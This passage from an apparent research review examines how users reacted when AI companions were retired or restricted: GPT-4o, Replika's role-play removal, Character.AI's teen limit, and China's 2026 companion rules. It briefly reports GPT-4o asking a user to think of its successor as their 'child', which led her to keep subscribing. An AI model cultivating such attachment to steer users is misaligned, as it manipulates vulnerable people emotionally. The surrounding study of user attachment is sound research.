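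The mood does not fit the prediction well either. Sixth Tone's opinion piece *Love in the Time of Algorithms* describes the August protest as a struggle to get GPT-4o back and the reaction to the January notice as "despair and mourning". Despair suggests that users saw the retirement as final, and on Laurin's account they should then have started to come to terms with it. Any who did would probably have stopped posting, and the number of posts did fall after February. But it would also have fallen if people had found another chatbot or got tired, and the hashtag counts don't show which of these happened.

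Sixth Tone follows one user who may have come to terms with losing GPT-4o, a Chinese student who made videos about her "digital husband". She had meant to cancel her subscription when the model was withdrawn, but instead she held a funeral for it and subscribed to its successor, GPT-5.2, after GPT-4o asked her to think of the new model as their child. She was performing for tens of thousands of followers, so her case is hardly typical.

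Lai found some evidence of reactance (resistance to losing a choice) in the first nine days. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Lai calls this suggestive because the group is small. People who use words like "forced" may also be more likely to write about rights anyway.

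A guaranteed option to return to an older model may reduce the loss for users who feel it, but it may also worry some who would otherwise have noticed nothing. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update to their companion. When the update made the companion cold towards them, mourning averaged 51 if they could not undo the change and 39 if the company let them return to the old version. When the companion had not changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

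Researchers could use Wu's data to check whether accounts that posted in August were more likely than newcomers to demand restoration in January. If so, that would fit the idea that success had taught them to protest. Researchers would still have to survey users about what they had expected, because the most committed people might have protested both times whatever happened in between.

### Replika's seven weeks without role-play

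On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. On 24 March, it partly reversed the removal by letting people who had joined before 1 February return to the original versions of their companions.

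De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the change, users wrote about 93 posts a day, and software classed a quarter of them as negative. Afterwards they wrote about 374 a day, of which 38% were classed as negative, and the share stayed higher than before for nearly a month. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found 65 were openly sad and 40 described the complete loss of a companion.

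*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares these posts by Replika users with reactions to the switch to GPT-5. The Replika users expressed more sadness and used more language associated with poor mental health. That makes sense, since Replika sells companionship and many people used ChatGPT for other things.

The Reddit data stop in February, so they cannot show whether opinion recovered once the feature returned. The researchers also did not track where people went. Some posts joked about the new filter, described ways around it, or asked for refunds, but a refund request does not establish that the user left.

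Replika's compromise restored the feature to users who had lost it but withheld it from new users. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, coded 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. He concludes that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can restrict a product without a strong backlash, which would support Replika's approach. His data cover only two days, so they don't show that an earlier removal would have been easier. Restricting only new users would avoid the backlash from attached users, but it would leave existing users exposed to whatever harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

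### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters that other users created, ended open-ended conversations for under-18s on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that the company enforces its age limits weakly and that anyone can easily sign up with a false age. It adds that young people still seem to have access, since many share their characters and funny conversations on TikTok.

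That evidence is anecdotal. No one appears to have counted how many teenagers stayed under a false age, moved to another app or stopped using AI companions. Staying is probably the most attractive option for someone attached to a particular character, because a rival app would not have that character.

It is also unclear what teenagers came to think of the limit. The closest evidence is about what companions mean to them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had judged relevant to teenagers. Users described companions as a source of comfort and a way to practise relationships, but also reported emotional dependence and harm to their schoolwork and social lives. Knowing that a companion was artificial did not protect them from grief or distress. The model inferred age from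 clues such as mentions of school and parents, so some writers may have been adults. The study looked for common topics and did not track how opinions changed after Character.AI's decision.

### China's rules on AI companions

China's rules cover every company that offers AI companions. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults. They also forbid companies to encourage emotional dependence. Companies must let users copy their chat histories, remind them after every two hours of continuous use, give notice before closing a service, and handle appeals.

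Several large companies went further and withdrew the characters that users had created in their general-purpose chatbots. Other companion apps kept operating under new restrictions. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled the following details from company notices and news reports in *When AI Companions Disappear*.

| App | What the company did | What it meant for users |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Withdrew its characters on 30 June | Had to copy their conversations beforehand |
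| Doubao | Withdrew its characters on 15 July | Could view old conversations until 15 October |
| Qianwen | Withdrew its characters by 15 July | Could export conversations before the closure |
| Maoxiang | Stayed open | Reminders after two hours, and blocks on some chats for minors |
| Xingye | Stayed open | Minors had to give a guardian's details and could not use it from 10 pm to 6 am |

The study covered 89 discussions, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. Some users kept their old accounts in case the companies restored their companions. Others moved to another app, taking descriptions of the character and records of past conversations with them. Some tried to rebuild a companion with their own software, although one person who was advised to do this had no computer. Others cancelled their subscriptions or said goodbye.

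Moving the records did not reliably restore the companion. One user was pleased that a transferred companion still knew details from earlier conversations. Another wrote that their companion's manner had changed and that the move felt like losing a lover a second time. An app can hold a complete chat history but fail to use it in conversation, or use it in an unfamiliar voice.

Many of these users objected to a uniform limit, not to regulation itself. They disliked that it treated adults like children and people with years of shared history like casual users. One would have accepted identity checks or reasonable fees in return for keeping an established relationship. Some said they had turned to AI because they lacked other emotional support, so a rule meant to protect them had left them with less support.

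Their proposals included stronger protection for minors, letting adults choose the companion's role, time reminders and limits on particular functions. They also asked for longer notice, complete exports of their data, read-only access to old conversations, help with moving to another service, and a way to appeal against decisions about their accounts. The rules already included several of these, such as time reminders, appeals and special protection for minors. Some people who were angry about the new rules may therefore have wanted similar rules, applied by a company that kept its service open.

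The study can't show how common any of these views were. Some commenters may never have had an AI companion. The researchers selected 120 discussions, but 31 had disappeared before they could be collected, including 14 of the 34 that began after the shutdown. The missing discussions might have shown more people adapting, or more anger. Chinese platforms also censor criticism of the government, which makes it safer to blame a company than a regulator.

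### A company's decision or a government's order

RedNote users disagreed about who was responsible. Some thought the new rules had left companies little choice. Others suspected the companies wanted to drop free services that earned little or to steer people towards paid products.

One user reasoned in a post that if the rules had really forced Doubao to withdraw its characters, more permissive companion apps should have faced restrictions too. Doubao and Maoxiang both belong to ByteDance, and Doubao's notice directed people to Maoxiang, so the user suspected a commercial motive and urged a boycott. A commenter replied that Maoxiang had its own safeguards and was meant for role-play. The remaining apps therefore gave users somewhere to go, but also a reason to think the closure had been unnecessary. Some users called people who moved to Maoxiang "traitors".

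In the Replika case too, a regulator acted first and the company went further than the order required. Users were unsure why the feature had been removed, and much of their anger was at the company. Many of the negative posts included words such as "refund" and "company". This anger is weak evidence that users thought the Italian order legitimate, because many may not have known about it. Customers who want a feature back will also complain to the company that can restore it, whoever they blame.

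No government ordered OpenAI to remove GPT-4o, yet users still spoke of rights and legitimacy. They argued that a company should not be able to end something they had paid for and built habits around without consulting them. OpenAI had a safety argument, since it had said that GPT-5 reduced the "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" seen with GPT-4o. In many posts, users rejected the idea that their attachment was unhealthy, much as some Chinese users did when the state imposed the rules.

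In Verasight's June poll, Americans preferred the government to AI companies as the final judge of whether a model is safe, but few of them had lost an AI product they used. In online discussion of the Fable 5 suspension, anger at the government faded while distrust of Anthropic grew.

What people can do about a limit also depends on who imposes it. Users who dislike a company's decision can switch to a competitor, and the risk of losing them may be one reason OpenAI brought GPT-4o back so quickly. A national rule binds competitors too, so a Chinese user can't avoid it just by switching apps. If people rationalize what they can't escape, they might eventually accept a government's order more readily than a company's. The government's order could also cause deeper resentment, because voters may feel that the state has no business in their private relationships.

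Users want time to prepare and a way to keep what matters to them, whoever decides to withdraw a product. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect regulation to end more relationships between users and chatbots, and write that no platform has deliberately designed a way to end them. Giving notice and letting users export their data costs a company little compared with keeping an old model running, but nobody has measured how much these steps improve people's opinion of the decision.

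No study appears to have compared how people react to losing the same AI product for different reasons. Researchers could tell users of a companion app that it will close in two weeks, varying only whether they attribute the closure to high costs, the company's own safety concerns, or a law that requires it. A fourth group could read that the law allows the app to stay open with safeguards but the company has chosen to close it, which is how some Chinese users saw their own situation. If that group rated the law as less legitimate than people who read nothing about the closure did, the company's decision to do more than the law requires would be reducing public support for the regulator.
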